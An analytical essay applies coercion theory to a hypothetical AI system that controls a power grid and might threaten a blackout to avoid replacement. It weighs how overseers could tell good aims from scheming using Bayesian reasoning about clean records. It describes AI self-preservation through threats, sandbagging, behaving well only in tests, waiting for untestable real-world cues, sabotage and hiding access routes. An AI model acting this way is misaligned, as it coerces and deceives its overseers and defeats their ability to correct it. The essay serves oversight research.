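Suppose the operator puts the chance of a blackout at r if it refuses and at s if it complies. A blackout would cost it H, and keeping the old system instead of a better one would cost it K. Refusing then costs rH on average and complying costs K + sH, so complying is the better choice only if

(r − s) × H > K.

The gap between r and s matters more than either probability alone. Suppose a blackout would be a loss of 100 and keeping the old system a loss of 30. If r is 0.6 and s is 0.1, the gap is worth 50, which is more than 30, so the operator renews. Then suppose the system takes over a second region and becomes much harder to switch off. The operator raises r to 0.9, but it also thinks that such a secure system will do as it likes, so it raises s to 0.7. The gap is now worth only 20, so the operator refuses, even though it believes the threat more than before.

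A more severe threat can make up for a weak assurance, up to a point. If the blackout would cost 200, the same gap of 0.2 would be worth 40 and the operator would renew. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) describes giving in as a "concession gamble", in which targets accept a larger risk of punishment after complying when the punishment for defiance is more severe. But they still need some assurance. If r and s are equal, no H is large enough, because complying does nothing to reduce the risk of punishment.

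A ransomware attack in May 2017 gives a rough idea of how well a threat works without an assurance. Hackers linked to North Korea encrypted files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim, but gave them little reason to think that paying would bring the files back. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, only about 300 victims had paid after a week, or little more than one in a thousand. Many of the others may have had backups or not cared about the files, so the missing assurance probably explains only part of the low payment rate.

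### Power and a reputation for restraint

Cebul and colleagues trace both of the target's beliefs to the challenger's power. A stronger challenger is more likely to win a fight and so more willing to start one, which makes its threat credible. For the same reason, it will be more willing to threaten again after the target gives in, and the target may see the present demand as the first of many. Their theory does not settle which effect is larger. A challenger needs some power to coerce anyone, but too much can work against it, and they think the tipping point is hard to specify in advance. (Their 2018 survey experiment found both effects.)

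Sechser argued that weak states defy threats to earn a reputation for toughness. Cebul and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that a target has nothing to gain by giving in if it expects intolerable demands whatever it does. A reputation for toughness would help the grid operator only if other AI systems, or later versions of this one, learned what the operator did. An operator that expects more demands either way would refuse even if nobody found out.

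Cebul and colleagues' remedy is a reputation for restraint, which a challenger earns by keeping the agreements it has extracted and making no further demands on targets who complied. This reputation serves as collateral, because a challenger that breaks its word will find coercion harder next time. It is also evidence that the challenger's aims are limited. After defeating Austria and France, Bismarck took no Austrian territory and bound Germany into a series of treaties, which for some decades helped to delay an alliance between France and Russia. Cebul and colleagues argue that a reputation for restraint offers a way out of the dilemma because it doesn't weaken a challenger's threats. They add that evidence of limited aims cannot stop a party from profiting by breaking its word later, and that only the fear of losing a valuable reputation might.

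An AI system would have trouble earning a reputation for restraint, because that takes a record of not repeating demands that others have met. A grid system that has run for five years without demanding anything has no such record, and overseers would presumably have removed a system that had one. It is also unclear whose reputation it would be. Among states, it can belong to a leader or to the country. For an AI system, it might belong to a particular trained model, a product name that covers several models, or the company that makes them.

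### How threats lose their conditions

Pauly gives several reasons why a coercer may punish someone who has complied. Pauly thinks many scholars treat assurance as automatic because punishment has a downside for the coercer, which already has what it wanted. That reasoning seems to fit the grid system, which would gain nothing from a blackout after renewal and would probably be switched off for causing one.

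The coercer may be insincere, as Japan was in 1941 when it kept sending diplomats to negotiate with the United States after deciding on war. Or it may want to make an example of the target, as Henry Kissinger did in 1975 when he called for air strikes on Cambodia even after the country had released the crew of an American ship.

A coercer may also attach several demands to one punishment. If the grid system threatens the same blackout over its contract, a neighbouring region and an audit it opposes, renewing the contract still leaves the operator at risk of a blackout. Pauly proposes giving each demand its own penalty, so that meeting one demand removes the penalty attached to it.

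A coercer may be unable to control its allies. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of a British fort and let the garrison leave, but his Native allies, who had come a long way to fight for plunder, attacked the retreating columns. Similarly, an operator that satisfied one AI system could face another with larger demands. The coercer can reduce the target's fear of this by buying off parties that might break the deal or excluding them from the bargaining. Even a coercer's own forces may be hard to stop. In 1940 a German commander had secured the surrender of Rotterdam, but his order to call off the bombers arrived late and they dropped sixty tons of bombs on the city. An AI system that set its switching commands to run on a timer would run a similar risk, since they could execute after the operator had given in.

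Finally, the coercer may change its mind because of what the concession reveals. Pauly argues that Saddam Hussein's Iraq tried to admit only what it thought its enemies already knew about its weapons programmes. An operator that agreed to abandon a secret plan to replace the grid system would confirm that the plan existed. The coercer can remedy this by saying beforehand how much it knows, so that the target has less to fear from admitting it.

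Pauly is mainly concerned with punishment immediately after compliance, and Cebul and colleagues with the next demand. The grid operator probably has more to fear from the next demand, because the system would still have its switching access after renewal. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* describes the ideally assuring threat as one that becomes ineffective when the target complies. In 2016 Turkey threatened to send Syrian refugees into Europe unless the European Union paid for their care. The threat weakened once the money was being used to house refugees in Turkey. A grid system could imitate this by asking for a contract under which it planned the schedule but no longer issued switching commands. But most things an AI system might demand, such as more time, regions or permissions, would strengthen its next threat.

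### When a party needs to give assurances

Schelling and Pauly count an assurance as part of every coercive threat, even when it is unstated. Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, use a formal model to study when negotiators use threats and when they use assurances. They find that threats are widely useful because they can win the threatener a better deal within the bargaining range. Assurances are necessary only when war would result without them, either because the sides place too little value on intermediate outcomes or because power is shifting. In the model, as Cebul and colleagues point out, leaders are punished at home for breaking a public assurance, but an AI system has no voters to punish it.

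Both conditions could hold in the grid case. An operator can't easily replace only part of its control system, and renewing the contract may itself shift the balance of power as engineers leave and manual procedures fall out of use.

The bargaining model from the previous section can show why a power shift does so much damage. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.3 this year and will be 0.6 from next year on, and a fight still destroys a fifth of the pot. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.56 of the pot every year. If they wait, the AI will insist on at least 0.48 from next year, which leaves them at most 0.52. The AI could let them keep the whole pot this year, 0.44 more than they would get by fighting, but they would then lose at least 0.04 in every later year, and after eleven such years the gain would be gone. If they care about more than eleven later years, and value each as much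 as this one, they do better to fight now, even though the AI is conceding all it can today and neither side is mistaken about anything. The AI could prevent the fight by promising to take less than 0.48 later, but once it was stronger nobody could make it keep that promise.

### Reassurance without a threat

A system with friendly aims could drop the threat and try to show that its goals are compatible with the operator's. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) compares the two kinds of signalling and finds reassurance harder, though not impossible. The basic difference is that a coercer is tempted to exaggerate how far its goals conflict with the target's, while a party offering reassurance is tempted to play the conflict down.

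Reassurance makes sense only if the receiver is unsure about the sender's goals and those goals are not so hostile that the sender would rather pursue them at once. The receiver must also be able to protect itself in a way that hurts the sender, as the grid operator can by replacing the system. A coercer that needs to give assurances has a more delicate task, because it must seem hostile enough to carry out its threat but not so hostile that it would do so whatever the target does.

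Power shifts can make reassurance hard to believe, because a rising state gains by looking cooperative even if its aims are hostile. An early challenge could provoke stronger states to stop its rise. In the early 2000s China cooperated with institutions led by the United States, but American observers knew that a hostile China would have had good reason to do the same. A rising state's threats are easier to believe. If it is only bluffing, it does better to back down now and return when it is stronger, so a rising state that stands firm probably means it.

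Another barrier is that honest reassurance is often risky. A state that really will fight can vow publicly to do so without fearing the penalty for backing down, because it won't back down. But a peaceful state that disarms becomes more vulnerable to others. It may therefore offer only half-measures, which a hostile state can easily copy. The grid system could face the same difficulty. A well-meaning system might keep its emergency switching access to prevent a real blackout, but a hostile one would give the same reason for keeping it.

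The last barrier is that observers may not know which issue motivates the sender. China's claims in the South China Sea might be about national identity, which matters little to the United States, or about control of shipping, which matters a great deal. A state with hostile aims has reason to claim the less worrying motive. Similarly, if the grid system resisted a software update, it might have found a fault that endangered the supply, or it might be resisting correction in general. Coercers have less reason to be vague about their motives, because they want concessions on the issues they care about most. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin easier to believe.

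### A growing system and one about to be replaced

An AI system that is growing in capability resembles Yoder's rising state. If its aims are hostile, it does best to cooperate while people can still stop it, so its good conduct may not last once they can't. A system facing replacement next month is more like a declining state. Its threats are credible now because it will never have a better opportunity. In Yoder's analysis, a rising state that is still relatively weak does best to make some concessions to a declining one, since it can get better terms later. Here the operator is the rising side. It could, for example, grant the system a short extension and use that time to restore manual control and revoke the system's access.

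The comparison with a declining state is imperfect. Yoder thinks such a state's future intentions matter less, partly because it has probably already shown its preferences at the height of its power, when it was freest to act on them. A grid system may always have worked under close supervision, so its behaviour at its peak is weaker evidence of what it wants. It could also do enormous damage in its last week, and a short extension is useful only if the operator can remove its ability to do that damage without triggering the blackout.

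A single system can fit both descriptions. One version may be due for retirement while later versions from the same company become more capable. If the old version values its own operation, it is declining. If it values a result that its successor will pursue just as well, it loses little by being retired and can wait, but this would not apply if a rival company's product replaced it. Which description fits therefore depends on what the system values, and its overseers are unsure of that.

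### What a promise of restraint has to cost

Patell and Guest consider a similar problem between states. They ask how the United States, if it were about to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI, could convince its rivals that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival.

They identify two main difficulties. The power-shift problem is that present behaviour and present penalties may mean little once the country is far stronger. A sum of money that looks enormous today, for example, could be trivial to an economy that AI had transformed. The type-shift problem is that a country's aims can change, because new people take office or because the same people want more once they can have it. ("Type" is the usual term for an actor's hidden aims.)

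A promise is more convincing if an actor with hostile aims would lose a lot by making or breaking it. Patell and Guest use Quek's classification of costly signals, which sorts them by when the sender bears the loss and whether the sender's later behaviour affects it.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty |
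| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | The immediate expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Assets left with a third party |

Their formal appendix gives a condition for tying hands to work. Let V be what an aggressive state would gain by exploiting its advantage, and m the penalty for breaking its promise. The state gets V − m if it breaks the promise and nothing if it keeps it, so it will hold back only if V ≤ m. If V is 50 and m is 30, it gains 20 by breaking the promise, but a penalty of 60 would deter it. Peaceful and aggressive states make the same promise in this equilibrium, so the promise doesn't reveal which type a state is, and it is believable only because the penalty is large enough to deter breaking it.

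Sunk costs do not have this effect. If the aggressive state has already spent 30, it ends up with 20 by exploiting its advantage and −30 by holding back, so the difference is still 50. It also gains more than a peaceful state from avoiding a preventive attack, so it will accept any sunk cost that a peaceful state would. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Reducible costs can work, and they do not rely on voters or allies to punish a broken promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But it is hard to say how many chips would be enough, and a country with overwhelming power might take them back.

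The rival also has to consider that America's aims could change. Suppose the rival would lose 10 units by launching a preventive attack and 200 if a dominant America defeated it. If the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive government, the rival should hold off only while it thinks a peaceful government has at most a 5% chance (10/200) of turning aggressive. An operator could reason the same way about replacing its system early. If it would lose 10 units by replacing the system early and 200 by losing the grid, a 6% chance that the system would turn hostile would justify replacing it. With a large enough penalty, a change of aims would matter less, because even a hostile system would lose by acting.

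Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about actual rivals, who may doubt that such an advantage is possible, or that the United States will get one or would want to use it this way. A modest signal could therefore be enough to keep them from attacking, and it may need to last only until they catch up.

The most ambitious option, called a foreclosure guarantee, is an action that makes the feared behaviour very difficult or impossible. A country could build AI systems that lack certain dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them even when ordered to. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Rivals who believed such a guarantee would be completely reassured, but developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that no secret system existed. Useful research might also lead to new weapons that the guarantee did not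 cover.

### Retraining, copying and replacement

Some of these measures suit an AI system better than others. Sunk and instalment costs look as weak for an AI system as they do for states, because a hostile system that expected to gain control afterwards could accept a year of reduced computing power as readily as a friendly one.

Tying hands and reducible costs only work if the system would lose something by breaking its word. In a sense it already would, because its overseers can stop running it. But a system that is about to be replaced has little left to lose, however well it has behaved, so this reason to keep its word mostly disappears just when its threat becomes most credible.

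Shutting down one copy of an AI system may be a small loss to the system if it cares equally about all its copies. The penalty would be much larger if overseers responded to one copy's attack by shutting down every copy. A public promise by the developer might be easier to enforce than one by the system, since the company has customers and a reputation to lose, but the company could keep that promise only to the extent that it controls the system.

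Retraining makes the type-shift problem routine. An update could change a system's aims overnight without changing its name, so a promise or a good reputation from before the update might no longer mean much. Overseers can test each new version and retrain it if they dislike what they find, which rival states cannot do to each other. But Patell and Guest note that someone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

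Foreclosure probably carries over best from states to AI systems, because the grid operator can revoke its system's switching access, whereas America's rivals cannot disarm America. A system that asked for this would be giving up its threat, which a coercer would ordinarily be reluctant to do. A system whose power was growing might still ask if it expected to regain the access later or had another way in that nobody knew about. The operator would also have to make sure that no other copy had the same access and that the system would not help build a successor without the restriction.

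One answer to the successor problem is for each AI system to help build the next only if the next will keep the same guarantee. Patell and Guest consider this idea but warn that it could permanently lock in badly chosen principles. It would also deliberately suppress people's ability to change a system's goals, an ability many researchers think is needed to prevent accidents. The operator would have more reason to trust the system's promise but less power to correct the system if the promise turned out to be bad.

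## What overseers can infer from a system that does no harm

Since promises of restraint are hard to trust, overseers are likely to judge an AI system mainly by its record. Suppose the grid system has run for five years without causing a blackout. That record has more than one possible explanation, though the system's operator may take it as proof of good intentions.

### Five explanations for harmless behaviour

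The system may have good aims and not want a blackout. It may be unable to cause one, or it may want to but fear being caught. It may be waiting for a better moment, such as the day it controls a second region. Or it may be bargaining, which here means that it holds back because, and only while, the operator gives it enough of what it wants.

How long a system will go on doing no harm depends on why it does none. If it has good aims, they should survive an increase in power, at least until someone retrains it. If it is unable to do harm, that lasts only until an engineer grants the missing permission. If it is afraid to do harm, the fear lasts only as long as the monitoring, and if it is keeping a bargain, the bargain lasts only until either side wants new terms. If it is waiting for an opportunity, it will act when people are least able to respond.

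It is hard to confirm that a system is unable to do harm, because AI strength is hard to judge, for the reasons Goldstein gives, and because a system can do badly in a test on purpose. It is also hard to rule out that the system is waiting, since Yoder's hostile rising states cooperate while they are weak. Economists have studied similar behaviour. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, analysed why players in a long game may try early on to seem "tough" or "benevolent". In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), an enemy has reason to behave like a friend for a while, because trust brings better opportunities later.

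Machines can behave like this without planning to. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with evolving digital organisms. The researchers wanted to avoid organisms that copied themselves too fast, so they checked the copying rate during particular episodes. The population evolved to copy slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time.

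### How far a clean record should move the odds

Bayes' rule determines how much evidence should change a belief. You multiply your starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true.

Suppose the operator's staff initially put the odds at 9 to 1 that the system is well-meaning rather than hostile, and that it has since had 100 occasions to cause harm. On each occasion, a well-meaning system avoids causing harm with probability 0.999, since it can still make mistakes, and a hostile one does so with probability 0.99. The chance of a clean record is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, for a well-meaning system and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, for a hostile one. The likelihood ratio is about 2.5, so a clean record raises the odds to about 22 to 1.

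The chance that the system is hostile has fallen from 10% to about 4%. In the previous section's example, a chance above 5% justified replacing the system early. On these numbers, overseers would keep the system because of its clean record.

But if a hostile system behaves exactly like a well-meaning one while it is weak, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 9 to 1 after 100 occasions or 100,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. If a method succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure is no evidence of safety.

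In practice, the staff would not know which kind of hostile system they might have. Imagine 100 systems, of which 90 are well-meaning, 5 are hostile and careless (with the 0.99 pass rate), and 5 are hostile and patient enough to copy the well-meaning ones. After 100 occasions, we should expect about 81 of the well-meaning systems, 2 of the careless ones and between 4 and 5 of the patient ones to have clean records. The odds that a system with a clean record is well-meaning have risen only to about 13 to 1, and most of the hostile systems that remain are patient. However long the record gets, these odds cannot go above 18 to 1, which leaves a chance of hostility slightly above the 5% threshold.

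### When the system knows about the tests

Kovařík and colleagues work through a similar problem for an AI coding assistant that might deliberately write insecure code. A company runs it on 1,000 tests and, if it finds no sabotage, uses it 10,000 times. The company initially gives even odds that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it has aims its developers would not want. If a misaligned assistant sabotaged 1% of tasks at random, 1,000 clean tests would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

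That calculation treats the assistant's behaviour as fixed. If a misaligned assistant can always tell a test from real use, it can pass every test and sabotage the real work, so the tests provide no evidence of alignment. If it can never tell, it has to choose one rate of sabotage for both. When it gains nothing from honest work, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests and then planting about ten vulnerabilities. In that case, passing every test raises the odds that the assistant is aligned only from even to about 2.7 to 1.

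The same formula applies to the fearful system. If honest work is worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as sabotage, its best choice is never to sabotage. The company then can learn nothing about the assistant's aims from its record, but the company is safe as long as the assistant cannot distinguish tests from real use.

A system that can only occasionally tell real use from a test may do best to wait for proof that it is in real use before doing harm. The grid system might wait for a hurricane that had already blacked out neighbouring networks, since no tester could stage one. It would pass every test, however many were added. If such proof turned up once in 1,000 real decisions, the system would have about ten opportunities to do harm in 10,000 decisions.

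Even knowing what a system is trying to achieve may not be enough to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects accurately. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models of the disease fit all the observations, but the first treatment is better for these patients under one model and the second is better under the other. Observers cannot tell which model the AI has, so they cannot predict which treatment it will choose. The paper also proves that behaviour alone cannot reveal how much harm an AI believes its decisions may do.

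More hopeful evidence comes from *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), which used hundreds of thousands of decisions by artificial agents with known profiles. Its methods identified the agents' motivations with 98–100% accuracy, but their belief systems only 34% of the time. These agents were not trying to mislead anyone, however, and according to the paper, accuracy would probably be lower for agents that were.

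If a record doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses, the conclusion depends on the starting odds. The 9 to 1 odds used here are invented, and people disagree widely about the real figure. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that as systems become more capable and meet a wider range of situations, they become less likely to carry the wrong goals into new ones. Someone persuaded by this would start well above 9 to 1, and might reasonably keep the system even if its clean record gave no evidence either way.

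### The rule of three

Overseers can use a clean record to estimate an upper limit on how often a system fails, but not to determine why it hasn't failed. If each trial has an independent chance p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. Under this "rule of three", after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

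After 100 clean occasions the limit is 3%, too high to rule out the careless hostile system, which fails 1% of the time. Ruling it out would take about 300 clean occasions. Kaur calculates that a model with no harmful answers to 520 test prompts could still give one up to 0.57% of the time, or about once in 174 prompts.

The rule came into AI testing from medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. For the grid system, an engineer should ask whether anyone would have noticed a small act of sabotage that looked like a switch wearing out.

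The limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety specialists also calculate it for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If only 4 of the grid system's 100 occasions came during storms, the exact limit for storms is about 53%, which is almost no reassurance. Overseers can't calculate a limit for conditions that never came up. Kaur found that the prompts in two well-known safety tests were more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary users' questions.

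The trials must also be independent. Ten occasions in the same quiet week may provide little more evidence than one. Kaur shows that if test prompts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. If a system is waiting, its trials are not independent at all, because one decision to behave well accounts for every pass.

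### Signs that separate the explanations

To tell the five explanations apart, overseers need evidence that would differ depending on which one is true. The table lists what we would expect under each when a system has, or appears to have, a dangerous capability. These predictions come from reasoning about incentives, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Explanation | Attached demand | Timing before a decision | Audience beyond the safety channel | Help removing the capability |
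|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good aims | None | Reports on discovery, whatever is pending | Only if the safety channel fails to act | Yes, and asks for nothing |
| Inability | None, unless it is bluffing | No pattern, unless it is bluffing | No pattern, unless it is bluffing | Has nothing to remove |
| Fear of being caught | None | Quiet, especially before a review | Avoids attention | Agrees under supervision, may omit things |
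| Waiting | None yet | Quiet or unusually helpful | Avoids attention | Agrees if it can regain the capability |
| Bargaining | Stated or hinted | Shortly before a decision it cares about | Includes people who can influence the decision | Refuses, delays or names a price |

A system with good aims and one waiting for a chance to act look the same in most columns of the table, so overseers can use it more reliably to detect coercion than to show that a system has good aims. A fearful or waiting system would usually not display its capability. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that a system that wanted to disempower people "would hardly serve its goals by telling us of its plans".

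A recent disclosure shows how the signs work in practice. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to publish and when. They asked for nothing in return, and they supported the government's call for a faster move to newer standards without these weaknesses.

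On the first three signs this looks like an honest warning, but the last is less clear. Moving to the new standards would make the discovery useless to an attacker, and the companies said they were restricting access to the findings and adding safeguards to their models. But they also kept their methods secret, which would suit a responsible discloser and someone who wanted to keep the capability equally well. People's fear is poor evidence that someone meant to frighten them, since good conduct did not prevent alarm here. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

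### Giving up the capability

Help with removing the capability is probably the most useful of the four signs, because a coercer that handed over its access would lose its threat. A hostile system loses nothing by promising not to use its switching commands, so both kinds of system will promise, and the promise doesn't change the odds that a system is hostile.

Suppose 90% of well-meaning systems would help engineers remove their access without asking for anything, and 30% of hostile ones would. Full cooperation then triples the odds that the system is well-meaning, from 9:1 to 27:1. This one act is stronger evidence than the 100 clean occasions in the earlier example. If the removal is complete, it also protects the operator from that blackout, even if the system is hostile.

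The help has to be unconditional. A system that offers to surrender its access in exchange for a two-year extension is using its threat to bargain. The operator might still accept the deal, but would learn that the system regards its access as something to trade.

Even a patient hostile system could give up access unconditionally if it expected to regain it, had a hidden way in, or thought that refusing would get it shut down. If patient hostile systems do this as often as well-meaning ones, the odds stay at 9 to 1, although the operator has still closed one route of access.

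A refusal wouldn't prove hostility either, since a well-meaning system might want to keep the commands for emergencies. With the percentages above, 10% of well-meaning systems and 70% of hostile ones would refuse, so a refusal would reduce the odds that the system is well-meaning to about 1.3 to 1.

Engineers can make it harder for a hostile system to imitate a well-meaning one by asking questions whose answers they secretly know. Suppose they have found several of the system's routes to the switching commands and ask it for a full list. If a well-meaning system would overlook a known route 10% of the time and a hostile one would leave one out 90% of the time, a complete list multiplies the odds that the system is well-meaning by 9, to 81 to 1. Kaur calculates that a single test with these rates is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary test prompts for a harm that an unsafe model commits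 once in a thousand prompts. To measure the real rates, testers would need to try the method on a model they know is hiding something. A clever system might also guess which routes the engineers had found and list only those.

### The cost of misreading an honest report

Overseers who look for threats may start to see every report of a dangerous capability as one. Suppose 100 AI systems, 90 well-meaning and 10 hostile, each discover that they have access they should not have. All the well-meaning systems report it, and 2 of the hostile ones report it as a threat, so about 1 report in 46 is a threat. If operators respond to every report by shutting the system down, 80 of the well-meaning systems might stop reporting. Then 2 of the remaining 12 reports would be threats, or 1 in 6. The operators' suspicion would seem more justified, and they would have lost 80 warnings.

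Developers who penalise a model whenever it reveals something alarming may train it to stop revealing such things, even if it has no wish to survive. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalised its o3 model for showing deceptive reasoning, and the model eventually learned to hide the signs of that reasoning while keeping the bad behaviour. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) is about the danger that safety penalties can select for misbehaviour that nobody sees.

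Developers face a similar choice. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that regulators would treat its report of a problem as a threat or a scandal, in which case it would lose 100. If it hides the problem, it has a 20% chance of being caught and losing 150. The expected loss is 50 from reporting and 30 from hiding, so a company that considers only its own losses will hide the problem. If the chance of a hostile reaction fell to 20%, the expected loss from reporting would fall to 20, and the company would do better to report.

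Government restrictions on a model can cause its developer large losses. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company disabled them for everyone. On 30 June the company announced that the department had lifted the controls (Willison, 2026). The department reportedly acted because of a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, so it was not punishing honest disclosure. Still, other developers could conclude that evidence of a dangerous capability may cost them weeks of sales.

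Competition gives developers another reason to stay silent. In Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a laboratory that warns of a dangerous capability also reveals something about its research progress, and a rival may respond by investing sooner. But Ding finds that if the laboratory's only reason to warn is to limit an accident that would hurt both sides, its warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident even though they sometimes speed up the rival. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal protection for developers who report risks early.

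### Evidence that would settle the grid case

The grid operator's staff had to decide whether they had received a threat, reassurance or an honest safety report. If the access logs are genuine, the system could have done harm. The fact that it sent anything is evidence against the explanations that it held back out of fear or is waiting to act. The most likely explanations are still that it has good aims or that it is bargaining.

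Much of the evidence that would distinguish an honest warning from a veiled threat is already in the operator's records. A system that had reported smaller access flaws in quiet months would deserve more trust than one whose first report came in the week of the decision. The staff should compare when the system discovered the access with when it told them. They should also check whether the report went only to the security team or also to the board, and whether it explains how to close the access, since engineers need that more than a simulated blackout.

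Suppose the staff would normally give 9 to 1 that such a report was honest rather than coercive. They judge that a coercive report would almost certainly arrive before the decision, and that an honest one had a 25% chance of arriving then, partly because a change of supplier prompts people to review permissions. The timing reduces the odds to 2.25 to 1. The report also went to the board, which they think twice as likely for a coercive report, so the odds fall to about 1.1 to 1. Then the system helps to remove all its access and asks for nothing. If that is nine times as likely from an honest system, the odds recover to about 10 to 1. (Multiplying like this assumes that, for a system with given aims, each sign is independent of the others.)

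The staff can also ask the system to state that the power will stay on no matter which supplier they choose, and to help with the handover. The statement is easy to make, but a coercer would be reluctant to make it because anyone who believed it would stop being afraid.

Finally, overseers can run copies of the system in a simulated control room and vary whether the operator plans to replace it. If the copies send the frightening report equally often either way, the timing was probably a coincidence. If they send it in 90% of runs with a replacement pending and 10% of runs without one, the timing was probably not a coincidence. Finding no difference would be less convincing than finding one, since language models have sometimes behaved differently when they suspected a test.

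## Threats between states: the record and a survey experiment

Threats between states have a long record, unlike threats by AI systems against institutions. Most of the recorded threats between states were explicit and made by strong countries against weak ones, and more than half failed.

### What counts as a successful threat

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded a material change from another and threatened military force if it refused. The definition excludes deterrent threats, wartime threats, and threats against rebels or terrorists. It also excludes demands that were not explicit, because a target might defy an unclear demand by misunderstanding it. The grid report would not qualify, since it contains no demand and any demand behind it is probably deterrent. The data therefore cover explicit conditional threats and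 are only indirect evidence about tacit displays.

Sechser counts a threat as a success if the target complied voluntarily and in full. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990 and an American-led coalition drove it out, so that threat counts as a failure even though the United States got what it wanted. Iran's release of American hostages in 1981 doesn't count as a success either, because the threat of force had faded by then. Of the 210 threats, 87 succeeded, or 41.4%. Two older datasets put the success rate of threats made to protect an ally at 59% and 50%, which fits the common view that deterring is easier than compelling. Sechser calls the comparison tentative because states make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

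The table shows how the success rate varies with four features of the challenger.

| Feature of the challenger | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spends more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 (36.2%) | 28 of 47 (59.6%) |
| Has nuclear weapons when the target has none | 6 of 33 (18.2%) | 81 of 177 (45.8%) |
| Makes a show of force | 81 of 162 (50.0%) | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |
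| Is a democracy | 26 of 65 (40.0%) | 61 of 145 (42.1%) |

Strong challengers did worse than weak ones, and challengers that mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres did four times as well as those that only talked. The second result seems to favour displays of force, but a state that means to fight will usually mobilise anyway, so the display may mark out the serious challengers without persuading anyone. Some of these challengers also went on to use force, which Sechser recorded separately, so the displays in these data were not always followed by restraint. None of the four comparisons adjusts for other differences between the cases.

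### Goliath's curse

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) uses reputation to explain why strength would make a threat less likely to work. A target that gives in loses what the challenger demanded and also shows that it yields to threats, which invites more demands. It may therefore fight a war it expects to lose to discourage the next challenge.

Suppose a small country would lose 10 by giving up a strip of land and 25 by fighting over it. If this were the only demand, the country would do better to accept it. But if giving in would lead to later demands that take another 20, and fighting would prevent them, the country would lose 30 by conceding, so it fights. The challenger could still get the land peacefully by asking for less or by paying the country more than 5 in compensation. Sechser argues that strong challengers tend to miscalculate here, because military strength makes them more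 likely to underestimate how much giving in would damage the target's reputation. A challenger that estimated the later losses at 12 instead of 20 would expect the country to lose only 22 by conceding, so it would make the demand confidently and be refused. Sechser's example is the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939.

Cebul and colleagues explain the same refusals without appealing to reputation. If the small country thinks war will eventually come whatever it does, it expects to lose 35 by conceding (10 from giving up the land and 25 from the war) and 25 by fighting, so it resists.

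The historical record does not settle which explanation is right. In a later study, Sechser found that targets were more likely to resist a challenger that was nearby, had been aggressive towards them before or could project power over long distances. All three make future demands more likely, so the result fits both explanations, and Sechser acknowledged that he could not tell from the data what the targets were thinking. The remedy depends on the explanation. If the target is protecting its reputation, the challenger should shrink the demand or pay compensation, but if the target expects endless demands, the challenger has to convince it that this one is the last.

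Both explanations assume that strength makes threats less effective, and it may not. Suppose a powerful state has 100 disputes. In 60 of them, the other side sees that it is outmatched and gives way before any threat is made. The other 40 opponents hold out and are threatened, and 15 of them give in. The state has got its way in 75 of 100 disputes, but a dataset of threats would show a success rate of 37.5%. A weaker state that had to threaten all 100 of its opponents and succeeded with 50 would show a rate of 50%, though it got its way less often. Political scientists call this a selection effect. States mainly threaten opponents who have not already given way, so the data omit the easy victories.

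### Nuclear weapons as the extreme case

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so every nuclear threat since then has involved withheld force. If states could reliably win concessions by displaying enormous destructive power without using it, nuclear states should be very good at winning them.

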